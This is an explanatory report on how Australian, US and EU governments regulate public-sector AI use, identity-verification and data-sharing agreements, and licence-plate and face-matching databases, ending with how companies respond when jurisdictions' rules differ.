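The state redesigned its framework in January 2026, according to techpartner.news' *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*. An adviser in the state's Office for AI told Digital NSW, the government's technology agency, that the old form could take more than 40 hours and left agencies to judge the level of risk themselves. The new form has 16 questions, including how autonomously the system works, what data it uses and what decisions it influences.

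Under Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), a spreadsheet scores the answers and produces a risk level and a list of reviews that the agency must complete, such as a privacy impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment or a cybersecurity review. The risk levels are low, medium, high and critical. An agency must enter high-risk and critical uses in its AI register and refer them to the state's AI Review Committee. It must also repeat the assessment whenever the system's features, data, purpose or decision context changes.

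The score reflects the system's intrinsic risk, meaning its risk before safeguards. According to Australian Government Architecture, a Commonwealth website, agencies using the older version considered referral if the risk remained high after they had applied all their safeguards. A team confident in its safeguards could therefore avoid the committee. Now it has to refer the system anyway, and can present the safeguards to the committee.

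Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, a case study for public servants, argues that an agency can no longer complete the assessment and decide for itself that nothing more is necessary. This is true of the follow-up reviews, but the agency still supplies the answers that produce the score, and Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* says that the committee's role is advisory and that agencies keep full authority over the decision. The committee is also only partly independent of government. A former human rights commissioner chairs it and several members are academics, but its members also include the head of Digital NSW and an assistant police commissioner.

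In August 2026 New South Wales replaced its AI Ethics Policy with an AI Operational Policy. The main duties, which Gliddon (2026) lists in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, require each agency to appoint an accountable official and register all its AI uses on a central platform. The registration process determines which uses need an assessment. The policy also replaces the state's own ethics principles with the eight national ones, so New South Wales has moved closer to the other governments on principles while keeping its own procedure.

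The Operational Policy isn't mandatory for local councils, universities or suppliers. A council in Sydney could use the same website chatbot as a state department without having to answer the 16 questions. The policy also excludes automation that follows fixed rules and doesn't generate predictions or recommendations used in decisions.

Risk assessments can also become outdated under a mandatory process. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reported on the state auditor's examination of Revenue NSW, the agency that collects taxes and fines. Since 2023, the agency had not revisited its risk assessments for the systems behind garnishee orders, which take money from debtors' wages or bank accounts. Under the new framework, agencies need not reassess existing systems unless their scope, risk or features have changed greatly, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments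 less "subjective"*.

### The Commonwealth's policy and its December deadline

Version 2.0 of the Commonwealth's AI policy took effect on 15 December 2025. It binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, roughly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, except the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community (Digital Transformation Agency (2026)). Corporate entities, which are legally separate, are encouraged but not required to follow it. One of these is CSIRO, the national science agency, whose data specialists helped New South Wales redesign its mandatory framework.

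The duties start in stages:

| Date | What agencies must have done or begun |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | Developed a strategic position on adopting AI |
| 15 December 2026 | Begun assessing new AI uses, created an internal register and named an owner for each use the policy covers |
| 30 April 2027 | Checked existing uses and applied the policy to those it covers |

An AI use falls within the policy if it meets any one of several criteria listed in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). For example, a use qualifies if it could cause more than insignificant harm, materially influences administrative decisions, is designed to use personal information, or is one the public may deal with directly without human review. The agency can also declare a use to be of elevated risk.

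For each covered use, officials first rate eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, privacy and loss of public confidence. They estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be, assuming only the agency's standard safeguards are in place. If every rating is low, the assessment can end there. If any is medium or high, officials must complete eight more sections on subjects such as fairness, reliability and people's ability to challenge a decision.

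A high rating brings further duties under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. A board or senior executive must oversee the use, someone must review it at least every 12 months, and the accountable official must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency. Its *Standard for accountability* says that such a report is not meant to prevent an agency from going ahead with the use. Like the New South Wales policy, this is an internal directive that the public generally can't enforce.

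The Commonwealth has also planned its own review committee. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, a list of planned measures, the committee was due to start with one or two high-risk projects in late 2026 and to review all high-risk projects by early 2027. The same list includes a central register through which agencies could reuse completed assessments of generative AI, including security and impact assessments. This would allow public bodies to accept one another's assessments, but only within the Australian Public Service, the federal civil service.

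### Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory

Victoria has treated the national framework as advice. *Prompt action* (2024), published by the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office a month after the framework's release, told departments that the framework was "a useful guide and check". Departments were to compare their plans with it but continue to follow their existing privacy duties, the state's data security standards and any relevant government-wide policy.

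Victorian agencies still face legal limits on how they use AI. In September 2024 the state's information commissioner found that a child protection worker had entered a family's personal information into ChatGPT while drafting a court report. The commissioner ordered the worker's department to block such tools for its child protection staff. The order was binding under a general privacy statute that predates ChatGPT.

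The Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, planned a procedure closer to New South Wales's but with different triggers. The ACT Government's *DRAFT ACT AI Policy and Assurance Framework* adopts the national framework to align the territory with other governments. Under the ACT Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft*, officials would assess AI built specifically for the territory and generative AI, even in an unmodified commercial product. Medium-risk and high-risk projects would go to an advisory group, whereas New South Wales refers only high-risk and critical ones.

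### One chatbot and three governments

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that helps people apply for government services. Applicants tell it about their income, health and family. In February 2027 a Commonwealth agency, a New South Wales agency and a Victorian department all want to use it.

The New South Wales Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* already gives a chatbot like this as its example of a high-risk system, because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. The agency must complete privacy, cybersecurity and legal reviews, meet accessibility requirements and send the system to the AI Review Committee.

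The Commonwealth's policy clearly covers the chatbot, because the public will use it directly and it will handle personal information. Its rating is less certain. Officials might judge a privacy breach to be unlikely and its consequences moderate, and so rate the privacy risk as medium. InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* illustrates how such ratings work using the policy's first version, in which a moderate consequence counted as high risk only if it was almost certain. With a medium rating, the Commonwealth agency would still need a full assessment, but it would only have to consider board oversight and wouldn't have to report the chatbot as high-risk.

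A New South Wales agency could rate a chatbot "high-risk" and a Commonwealth agency could rate the same chatbot "medium-risk", and both could be correct under their own rules. New South Wales rates the risk of a system without safeguards, while Commonwealth officials estimate how likely and how serious the harm is with their standard safeguards in place.

The Victorian department must comply with the state's privacy and security rules, and its own policy may also require an AI assessment. The national framework alone does not require one.

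| Government | Document | Who signs or decides | What the others can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth | AI impact assessment, including the check that the policy covers the use | An assessing officer completes it and an approving officer approves it | System description and test results, but not the rating |
| Commonwealth | Entry in the register | The use's owner registers it with the accountable official | Basic description |
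| Commonwealth | Privacy impact assessment, if the privacy risk is high | The agency, under its own procedures | Account of what data the system collects and where it goes |
| Commonwealth | Report of a high-risk use, if rated high | The accountable official sends it to the Digital Transformation Agency | Very little |
| New South Wales | Registration and 16-question assessment | A responsible officer completes it, and the agency records its sign-off | The answers about the product itself |
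| New South Wales | Privacy, cybersecurity, legal and accessibility reviews | The agency, with its own specialists | Security and accessibility test results |
| New South Wales | Referral to the AI Review Committee | The committee advises and the agency decides | The advice, if the agency shares it |
| Victoria | Privacy and security assessments | The department, under its own procedures | Data and security findings |
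| Victoria | AI assessment, if department policy requires one | Whoever that policy names | Depends on its content |

The vendor can prepare one set of evidence for all three customers: a description of the model, a diagram of where personal information goes, and the results of security, accuracy and accessibility tests. Governments can share this evidence, but each government's officials still have to decide whether it is good enough and need not accept another government's conclusion.

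Legal reviews of privacy will not transfer between customers, because each has to apply a different privacy act. A review for the Commonwealth won't settle whether Victoria may collect the same health information. Accuracy tests transfer only in part, because a chatbot that correctly explains the age pension may still give wrong answers about public housing in New South Wales. Each agency needs to test the chatbot on its own services.

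The Commonwealth agency cannot submit the state's completed form instead of using the federal tool, either. It may substitute an internal process only if that process covers all the tool's provisions and reaches the same or a higher risk outcome, and the state form's 16 questions won't meet that test. A state officer in Sydney could answer those questions fairly quickly from a completed federal assessment, but would still have to enter the answers and complete the required reviews.

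The redesign in New South Wales may have reduced this duplication more than stronger national wording would have. The state government says its assessment now takes less than 30 minutes, and repeating a half-hour form for a second government adds little work. But the estimate doesn't include the privacy, security and legal reviews or the wait for the committee, which probably account for most of the remaining burden.

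Even a joint project would not produce one assessment for all three. Under the federal guidance, agencies that lead a project together are to choose one of them as the contact point, but the tool is for Australian Government teams. A New South Wales agency that joined the project would still have to follow the state's policy.

The three customers could also face different requirements after the launch. Suppose the vendor adds a feature that lets applicants upload medical certificates. New South Wales must repeat its assessment because the features and data have changed. The Commonwealth must recheck its assessment if the change to the use is "material", which this one probably is. Whether Victoria must reassess may depend on the department's own policy, although its privacy duties apply to the certificates from the first upload.

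If the committee in New South Wales then found that the chatbot misread certificates in languages other than English, it would advise the agency that had referred the system. The other two customers might learn of the problem only if that agency or the vendor told them. They could reduce this risk with contracts that require the vendor to pass on serious findings from any government customer.

The Commonwealth agency would face a stricter limit if it wanted the chatbot to decide applications as well as help people make them. Under the federal guidance, an agency generally needs express authority in legislation to automate an administrative decision under an act, and no government's assessment could provide that authority.

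### The guardrails that stayed voluntary

None of these government policies directly binds the company that made the chatbot or a private clinic that uses it to book patients. The Commonwealth began considering binding rules for such companies before it published the national framework, which mentions "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk settings as an option under consideration.

In September 2024 the federal industry department proposed ten guardrails for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. They would have had to do the following:

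- assign responsibility for AI within the organisation
- manage risks
- protect and check data
- test and monitor systems
- allow for human control
- tell people when they are dealing with AI
- let people challenge outcomes
- share information along the supply chain
- keep records
- assess whether they complied

The government also consulted on how to enact them, with options that ranged from amending existing laws to passing a separate AI act.

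At the same time it published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which also had ten guardrails. The first nine were essentially the same, so a company that followed the standard would have been well prepared for the law. The tenth called for consulting affected people in the voluntary version but required a formal compliance assessment in the mandatory one.

The guardrails did not become law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing them until the government had finished looking for gaps in existing law. In October the National AI Centre condensed the voluntary standard into six practices in its *Guidance for AI Adoption*. The National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, relied on existing laws and regulators instead of a separate set of AI duties. It also backed a new AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise the government.

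As of December 2026, the ten guardrails are not law and the six practices remain voluntary. The clinic can decline to follow either without direct penalty, but it must still comply with general law on privacy, consumer protection and negligence, including the Privacy Act's new disclosure duty where it applies.

The Commonwealth now plans to legislate in early 2027. The duties it announced in November, such as third-party evaluation and incident reporting, resemble some of the guardrails proposed in 2024 but are meant for developers of frontier models. The 2024 proposal would also have covered companies that used AI in high-risk settings. If Parliament enacted only the November duties, the developer of the chatbot's underlying model might have to report a serious incident, but the clinic would have no new AI-specific duty.

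### New South Wales's law on digital work systems

New South Wales has legislated for private employers in one area, work health and safety. In February 2026 its Parliament passed amendments to the state's work health and safety act on "digital work systems", a term that covers algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. An employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that such a system does not put workers' health and safety at risk when it allocates work. The employer must also consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, unreasonable surveillance or discrimination.

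For example, a warehouse in Sydney might use software that raises each worker's hourly target after a fast shift. If the targets lead people to skip breaks or lift unsafely, the state's safety regulator could take action against the employer, even if the vendor designed the formula. The employer would need to show what it had done to find and control the risk. Showing that the software met the National AI Centre's guidance would not be enough.

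The amendments also let union officials who hold a safety entry permit inspect a digital work system when they suspect a breach. Business groups objected that this could expose confidential information, and Parliament added safeguards, including 48 hours' notice and guidelines from the regulator. The amendments take effect on dates the government proclaims, so employers have to check whether the duty and the inspection power have started.

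The corresponding national rules specific to AI are advisory. In July 2026 Safe Work Australia, which develops national safety policy and model laws, released guidelines on the risks of new technology at work. The agency warns that introducing or changing AI may create or alter health and safety risks (Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*). In October a major safety review proposed new protections from AI and workplace surveillance (ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*). Those proposals will bind employers only if governments enact them.

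Safe Work Australia's document is guidance, so it cannot override the New South Wales act under section 109 of the Constitution. If the same company ran a warehouse in Melbourne, Victoria's general safety law would still require it to provide a safe workplace, so far as is reasonably practicable. But New South Wales has written the link between software and workload into its statute, which should make it harder for an employer there to argue that the formula was only a technical matter.

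The amendments also apply to public employers under the state's safety act. A hospital that uses AI to assign nurses' shifts could therefore need both an assessment under the state's AI policy and a separate check of the workloads the software creates. Only the second duty comes from a statute that a safety regulator can enforce. A federal agency using the same software in the same state would not be subject to the amendments, because a separate Commonwealth safety act governs its workplace.

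## Data-sharing agreements and limits inside shared databases

South Australia has no general privacy statute, but its agencies must agree in a contract with the Commonwealth to follow the federal privacy principles before they can check identity documents through Australia's national services. A data-sharing agreement can therefore extend one government's duties to another that has no equivalent law, though the remedies for breaching those duties don't automatically apply. These agreements mostly regulate records, so it is often unclear whether they cover an AI model trained on those records or the model's inferences about people.

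### Australia's identity-checking services

The *Identity Verification Services Act 2023* authorises the federal Attorney-General's Department to run three systems. One hub relays requests to check the written details on a document, and another relays requests to compare a person's face with an official photograph. The third is the national driver licence database, where states pool copies of their records. The services may compare one face with many records only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses.

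In 2024–25, 2,228 organisations used the document service about 133 million times, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *IVS Newsletter* (2026). Only one government agency used face verification, about 2.5 million times. The department expected to open face verification to companies later in 2026. Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria have signed agreements for the licence database. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *NSW Driver Licence Photos to Be Incorporated into Federal Biometric Facial Database* (2026) describes a bill that would allow New South Wales to add its photographs.

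Every organisation that requests a check must sign a participation agreement with the department, and so must every government body whose records the services use to answer one. States that put licence records in the national database also sign a hosting agreement.

### South Australia's promise by contract

A state agency can meet the Act's privacy test in three main ways. The federal Privacy Act may already cover it, or it may be subject to a state privacy law listed in federal rules. Otherwise, it must agree to comply with the Australian Privacy Principles as if the Privacy Act covered it. The *Identity Verification Services Rules 2024* (2025) list privacy laws from New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland, Tasmania and the two territories, but none from South Australia or Western Australia.

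Most of Western Australia's new privacy statute took effect on 1 July 2026, according to PM Lawyers' *Western Australia’s Privacy Reforms commenced on 1 July 2026* (2026). But a state law counts for this test only once the federal minister adds it to the rules, and in late July the Federal Register of Legislation still listed the June 2025 version of the rules as the latest. Western Australian agencies therefore probably still needed the contractual promise, even though state law now required much the same of them.

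South Australia relies on an Information Privacy Principles Instruction that its Cabinet issued in 1989. The instruction binds state agencies through the chain of command, as New South Wales's AI policy binds agencies in that state. The Privacy Committee of South Australia's *2024-25 Annual Report* (2025) explains that the committee refers privacy complaints to the appropriate authority and can exempt agencies from the principles. In May 2025, for example, the committee let police give the Australian Football League the names, addresses and photographs of people they had arrested, reported or ejected at matches, so that the league could ban them.

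The committee can exempt an agency from the state's rules, but not from the agency's contract with the Commonwealth. A housing agency exempted from the state's limit on disclosure, for example, would still have to keep its promise to the federal department.

The contract is less useful to a person whose data the agency misuses. *Document Verification System & Information Privacy*, a leaflet from the South Australian agency Consumer and Business Services, tells customers that the agency must comply with the federal Privacy Act when it checks their documents. This describes the standard fairly but could mislead people about the remedy. Under section 10A of the identity services act, the federal regulator can investigate a breach of the agreement's privacy terms as an interference with privacy only if the party that broke them is subject to the Privacy Act. An agency that has only agreed to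 follow the privacy principles appears to fall outside this provision.

Someone in Adelaide could still complain to the agency or the state committee, and the federal department could cut off the agency's access to the services. But the person would ordinarily have no claim under the contract, because they are not a party to it. Parliament of Australia's *Key issues* records that Professor Santow, a witness at a Senate inquiry into the bill, called its reliance on existing privacy law a "very weak, flimsy protection" that was better than nothing. The criticism is strongest in a state without a privacy statute.

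According to Service SA's *National Driver Licence Facial Recognition Solution*, the state automatically adds South Australian licence holders' details, including their photographs, to the database. Licence holders cannot opt out, although an organisation needs their express consent for each face check.

### Whether the clauses reach AI models

Suppose a bank keeps the results of its identity checks and uses them to train a model that predicts fraud. The bank has signed a participation agreement, but the act that prescribes the agreement's terms does not mention training AI models. Whether the bank has breached the agreement depends on five kinds of clause.

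An organisation may request a check only to verify someone's identity or to protect a person with an assumed identity. The agreement must not permit use of the information for marketing, market research or building a profile of the person, including one that tracks behaviour. A model that learns general signs of fraud isn't clearly any of these, but one that kept a running risk profile of each customer would be much closer to a prohibited use.

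The department has more freedom than the bank because the Act lets it use the information it collects to develop identity verification services, which could plausibly include training a better face-matching model on licence photographs. Service SA tells drivers that the state keeps full control of its images, and the Act requires agreements to let governments limit the use of records they supply. But the first face-verification agreement under the Act did not clearly give them that power. The federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), reported the omission in its *Identity verification services assessment report* (2024), and the department promised to correct it.

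The agreement must prohibit the bank from passing on "identification information" it received through a check, unless the law requires it or the agreement specifies a lawful exception. The Act defines this information broadly to include facial images, the numerical templates that software derives from them, and the results of comparisons. The bank therefore couldn't simply send the results to an outside AI company for training.

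It is less clear whether the bank could sell the finished model. A model's weights don't usually relate to one individual, but a model that could reproduce a face from its training data might disclose identification information. A fraud score based partly on a failed match is also hard to classify, because it reveals something about the match without including the result.

Poor drafting can narrow the clause further. OAIC's *Identity verification services assessment of the Document Verification Service Hub* found that the agreement for businesses restricted disclosure only of an "Identification Match Result", not of all identification information. The department replied that the term appeared to be a drafting error and agreed to consider a change.

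The clause on equivalent privacy protection probably covers inferences better than the others do. The Australian Privacy Principles cover opinions about an identifiable person, true or not, and the regulator's 2024 guidance on AI treats inferences as personal information. If the bank's model labelled a customer a likely fraudster, the bank would need a permitted reason to use or disclose that label. The principles also limit the use of the original records for training, but they restrict a model much less if it no longer contains anyone's information.

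Every user of the document service must audit its own use and send the department a report each year. By June 2026 the department had received more than 900 of these. An independent auditor also examines a sample of private-sector users, which must cooperate if selected, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *DVS Independent Audit Program*. The OAIC's annual assessment covers only the department, so in 2025 the OAIC read the agreements of the three largest users but did not assess how those users handled data.

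A record of requests can show that the bank checked a customer's licence on a certain day, but not whether an engineer later copied the result into a training set. To find that out, an auditor would need to inspect the bank's own systems and ask where the model's training data came from.

The department can suspend or end an organisation's access for breaking the agreement. It did neither in 2024–25. Suspension would stop the bank from making new checks, but the fraud model would keep working. By contrast, the FTC's settlement with Rite Aid required the company to delete facial recognition models derived from its customers' images. An Australian participation agreement could impose a similar duty, but the Act doesn't require one.

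The Privacy Act covers the bank, so section 10A adds the risk of regulatory action, while a South Australian agency might face only suspension. The *Terms of Reference* from the Attorney-General's Department for two reviews of the identity services act include whether civil penalties should apply to breaches. The reviews should finish by 14 June 2027.

### One face check across three governments

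In a hypothetical case set in 2027, a South Australian housing agency lets people apply online. One applicant has recently moved from Melbourne and still holds a Victorian driver licence. Victoria has connected its licence records, and the agency has signed an agreement for face verification.

| Step | Rules that apply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant consents and takes a selfie | South Australia's instruction, and the consent and privacy terms in the agency's contract | How the applicant can enforce them |
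| The hub relays the request | The federal identity services and privacy acts, including duties to encrypt the data | Very little, since the hub keeps only data about the transaction |
| Software compares the selfie with the licence photograph | The federal acts, the hosting agreement and any limits Victoria has set on its records | How accurate the match must be |
| The agency receives the answer | The contract's limits on disclosure and on keeping the selfie | Whether an inference from the answer counts as identification information |
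| The agency rejects the application after a failed match | South Australian administrative law | Whether a failed match alone is a good enough reason |
| The agency trains a fraud model on failed matches | South Australia's instruction and the privacy principles in the contract | Whether anyone can make the agency delete the model |

Victoria's privacy law governs the Victorian road agency that supplies the record, but not the housing agency in Adelaide that receives the answer. The housing agency is subject to its own state's instruction and its contract. Victoria can influence what happens there only through the terms on which it supplies its records.

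The Act requires the department to report each year on the accuracy of its face-matching systems but sets no minimum accuracy. If the software failed to recognise the applicant because the licence photograph was nine years old, the agency would not necessarily have broken any rule by using the service. The agreement must bar the agency from using the result as its only evidence of identity in court, but the Act has no similar rule for an ordinary housing decision.

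An older political agreement partly fills that gap. According to IDMatch's *Response to Recommendations*, under a 2017 agreement between the governments, the services are not meant to be the sole basis for resolving someone's identity, and agencies should have a way to review adverse decisions based on a match. The applicant could cite the agreement when asking for a review, but would probably need to rely on South Australian administrative law to challenge a refusal in court.

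### Enforcing Australia's data-sharing rules

The identity services act covers only identity checks. For other federal data, the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 lets Commonwealth agencies share records with state governments and Australian universities, but only to deliver government services, inform policy or conduct research. The scheme does not permit sharing for law enforcement, and it does not oblige states to send their own records to the Commonwealth.

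The 2022 act deals with unequal privacy laws in a similar way. Its contents list (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) includes a "privacy coverage condition" and a section on complying with a term equivalent to the Australian Privacy Principles. A state agency without a suitable privacy law can accept that term in its data-sharing agreement.

The act is stronger than the identity services act in two respects. It penalises unauthorised sharing, collection or use, so the consequences can go beyond losing access. It also regulates the output of a data-sharing project, including data produced from the shared records. If a university trained a model on federal disability records, the model's weights would probably be part of that output, and the university could use them only as the act and the agreement allowed.

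Few organisations use the Data Availability and Transparency Act. iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat* reported that agencies had registered only eight agreements and, by mid-2024, had created one dataset under the act, the National Disability Data Asset. A statutory review by Stephen King reached Parliament on 3 March 2026. The review made 15 recommendations, including that Parliament keep the act but amend it significantly, according to Holding Redlich's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2026).

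The act will expire on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament extends it (Department of Finance, *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022*). In June 2026, the government was still considering its response to the review (Office of the National Data Commissioner, *Statutory review of the DAT Act*). If the act lapsed, agencies would need another legal basis for new sharing, and agreements that relied on its penalties would be much weaker.

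The 2021 intergovernmental agreement on data sharing is much broader than either act. It commits the Commonwealth, states and territories to share data by default when they can do so lawfully, securely and ethically. Like most agreements between Australian governments, it is a political commitment that a court would not enforce as a contract. If Queensland refused to share hospital data, federal ministers could complain to their Queensland counterparts but couldn't obtain damages or a court order under the agreement.

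Unlike the 2021 agreement, both acts can therefore support enforcement. The 2022 act offers stronger remedies against an organisation that misuses data, at least until April. The identity services act relies mainly on suspension when a state agency is outside the Privacy Act. Under that act, the department's staff and contractors also commit a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, if they access or disclose protected information without authority.

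### State limits on licence-plate data

American police networks show what happens to a local legal limit when many governments search the same database. Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing vehicles and use AI to read their plates. Flock Safety, a major vendor, lets a police department search the cameras of other departments that have agreed to share, sometimes nationwide.

Some states restrict how their police share license plate data. California lets agencies share it only with other public agencies, and its attorney general interprets this as excluding federal and out-of-state agencies. Since 2024, Illinois has barred police from sharing the data for immigration enforcement or for investigations into reproductive health care that is lawful in Illinois. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 limits the reasons police may search the data, generally requires them to delete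 it after 21 days, and restricts disclosure outside the state.

These laws regulate the local police who hold the data, because immunity between governments would make a direct state ban on federal searches hard to defend. The police and their vendor then have to turn the legal limit into settings on the network. They generally have three tools:

- An *access list* records which agencies may search which cameras or databases. The system should reject a request from an agency that isn't on the list.
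- A *purpose code* records why someone is searching. The system can accept a code for a stolen car and reject one for immigration enforcement.
- A *query log* records who searched, when, for what and with which stated reason, so an auditor can look for violations afterwards.

An access list limits searches only if the database is set up to enforce it. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state announced that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection search Illinois cameras during a pilot programme, in violation of state law. Flock paused its federal pilots. In October, researchers at the University of Washington reported that at least eight police agencies in Washington State had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol that year. They also found signs that the Border Patrol had searched other agencies' networks without their explicit agreement.

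Police in Mountain View, California, disclosed in early 2026 that federal agencies had searched data from one of the city's cameras in 2024. A nationwide search setting had been on without the department's knowledge. A state law and a local policy prohibited this kind of sharing, but neither could prevent it while that setting was on.

Someone on the access list can also run searches on behalf of someone who isn't. Local officers have run searches to help federal immigration agents, and in early 2025 a federal drug agent used the login of an officer in Palos Heights, Illinois, for immigration searches. The access list didn't stop the agent because the officer's account was authorised.

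A purpose code depends on the honesty of the person who enters it. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras nationwide, including some in Illinois, for a woman who had had an abortion, and an officer typed that reason into the search. A filter could have blocked that wording, but it could not have blocked the same search if the officer had typed "missing person". The sheriff said the search was for the woman's safety.

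Flock changed its system after these cases. It labelled federal agencies as a separate kind of user, removed them from its statewide and nationwide searches, and added filters for searches that some states' laws prohibit. It also introduced a list of offence types to replace vague reasons such as "investigation". These changes should prevent many accidental violations, but they do much less to stop an officer who selects a false offence.

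The logs have probably been the most useful tool, because journalists, researchers and state officials used them to find most known violations, though often months later. Enforcement takes even longer. California's attorney general warned police about out-of-state sharing in 2023 but did not sue the city of El Cajon over it until October 2025.

A state law that restricts access to individual plate records may also fail to cover models trained on the data. Flock's standard customer terms have allowed it to train machine-learning models on anonymised customer data. If a model learns only to read dirty number plates from Illinois images, a federal agency's use of it elsewhere does little harm to Illinois drivers. A model that learned from those drivers' journeys which travel patterns were suspicious would be more troubling, because federal agents could benefit from the data without searching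 it.

### Driver records through Nlets

Police also exchange driver and vehicle records through Nlets, a non-profit network that the states own. Nlets doesn't keep a national copy of the records. When an officer in Ohio looks up a New York driver, Nlets passes the request to New York's system, which normally responds within seconds and without a New York official reading the request.

States can refuse requests from particular agencies, but many state officials may not have known how much they were sharing. In November 2025, Democratic members of Congress warned governors that federal immigration agencies could look up drivers' data through Nlets. According to their letter, the network carried more than 290 million queries for this data in the year to October 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made about 290,000 of these, and its investigations branch made about 600,000 more.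 The letter named Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Washington as states that had restricted ICE's access.

The federal driver privacy statute that the Supreme Court upheld in *Reno v. Condon* generally permits states to disclose records to government agencies for official work but doesn't require them to, so a state can set a stricter rule. New York's Green Light Law, passed in 2019, bars its motor vehicle department from giving records to agencies that primarily enforce immigration law, unless they have a court order or judicial warrant. A federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's challenge to the law in December 2025.

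New York also tries to control what happens to records after its system releases them. Recipients must first certify that they will not use the records for civil immigration enforcement or pass them to an immigration agency. This onward-disclosure clause is much like the Australian one, and New York can enforce it similarly, by ending a recipient's access.

If a sheriff's office in another state violated its certification that it wouldn't use New York's driver records for immigration enforcement, New York could cut off its access, but the office's deputies could then no longer check New York drivers at the roadside. New York might hesitate to impose a penalty that could harm ordinary policing in both states. The certification also doesn't clearly cover a model that the office had trained on years of lawfully obtained records, unless using the model for immigration enforcement counts as using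 the records.

### Facial images under Prüm II

The EU has made the terms of exchange binding law. Regulation 2024/982, known as Prüm II, sets common rules for searches between national police databases. It adds facial images to an older system for DNA profiles, fingerprints and vehicle registrations. Because it is a regulation, member states don't need a participation agreement with one another. Denmark is exempt under its treaty protocol.

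A central router will carry the requests but not store the images. Searches through it can begin only on a date that the European Commission sets after successful tests. Member states must make available images of suspects and convicted people from their criminal databases, and may add images of victims if national law allows it. Australia's licence database, by contrast, holds photographs of people not suspected of a crime.

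Suppose Spanish police have a camera image of an unknown burglar and want to search the French police database. Spanish law determines whether the officers may start the search, and the regulation requires the search to concern an individual case. The router sends the image to France, where software compares it with French records and returns a list of likely candidates without their names. A trained Spanish officer must then review the list and confirm any match.

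Spain can ask for the person's identity only after that. France must normally send a name, date of birth and other basic details within 48 hours, unless French law requires a judge to approve the disclosure first. French law can therefore apply at a second point, after the search but before France identifies anyone. Nlets, by contrast, normally returns a driver's details in its first response.

Prüm II also restricts later use more firmly. Spain may use the French data only for the purpose for which France supplied it, unless France authorises another. Training a Spanish face-matching model on French images would almost certainly need France's permission. As in Australia, it is less certain whether the rule would still cover the model once Spain had lawfully trained it and deleted the images.

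National data protection authorities supervise the police in their own countries, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU agency that runs the router. If a member state persistently ignored the regulation, the Commission could take that state to the EU's Court of Justice. Housing applicants in South Australia have no comparable authority above both governments to turn to, except the ordinary courts.

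National criminal laws still differ under the regulation. A member state may search facial images only for an offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison under its own law. If an act carried a maximum sentence of one year in prison in Spain but only a fine in France, Spanish police could search French images for a suspect, but French police could not use the same network to search Spanish images for that offence.

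## What developers and agencies do when the rules differ

A company that sells one product under several governments can apply the strictest rule everywhere, build separate versions, withdraw from the strict jurisdiction, or change little and risk a penalty. It has more freedom than police who search another country's database, who have little choice about whose rules they follow. Public agencies face similar choices to companies, but a state hospital can't withdraw from its state.

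### Four responses to a mismatch

The best choice for a company depends mostly on what separate versions cost, how much it earns in the strict jurisdiction, how likely enforcement is, and whether one product can satisfy every rule. Suppose a company earns $300,000 a year from a hiring tool in a state that passes a strict law. Adding the required safeguards for all its customers would cost $100,000 a year, and maintaining a separate version for that state would cost $180,000. If the company ignores the law, it has a 5% chance each year of a $1 million penalty, an expected cost of $50,000 a year.

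On these invented figures, ignoring the law is cheapest. If the regulator becomes more active and the chance of a penalty rises to 20%, the expected cost of ignoring the law is $200,000, so adding the safeguards everywhere becomes cheaper. If another state then forbids one of the safeguards, the company needs separate versions. If it earned only $60,000 in the strict state, it would do better to leave that state. Real companies also care about their reputation, and few can estimate the chance of enforcement this precisely.

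Following the strictest rule everywhere makes most sense when the rules differ only in degree, such as in how quickly a developer must report an incident. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories of the EU's code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. A developer that reported both within New York's 72 hours would generally meet the European and Californian deadlines too. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states, but it gives no example of an AI company that has adopted a single practice to avoid doing so.

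The closest documented example is from X, Elon Musk's social network. In late December 2025, users had its chatbot, Grok, alter photos of real people to show them in bikinis or lingerie. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California opened an investigation. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X first limited the feature to paying users, then blocked such edits worldwide. Since these edits are not illegal everywhere, X held all its users to a limit that only some governments' laws required.

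Public outrage probably influenced X as much as the law did. The morning after X announced the limit, the Associated Press found that free users could still reach the editing tool and that it still produced images of people in bikinis for an account in California (PBS News' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026)).

A company may also apply one strict policy to all its customers because it can't tell which of them a rule covers. For example, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026 after an order that covered only foreign nationals.

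X chose separate versions for a related feature. DW reported that X said it would "geoblock" the creation of images of real people in revealing clothes, switching the feature off only where such images are illegal. Geoblocking is cheap because the software only has to estimate where a user is, but users can often evade it by disguising their location. Separate versions cost much more when the rules require differently trained models.

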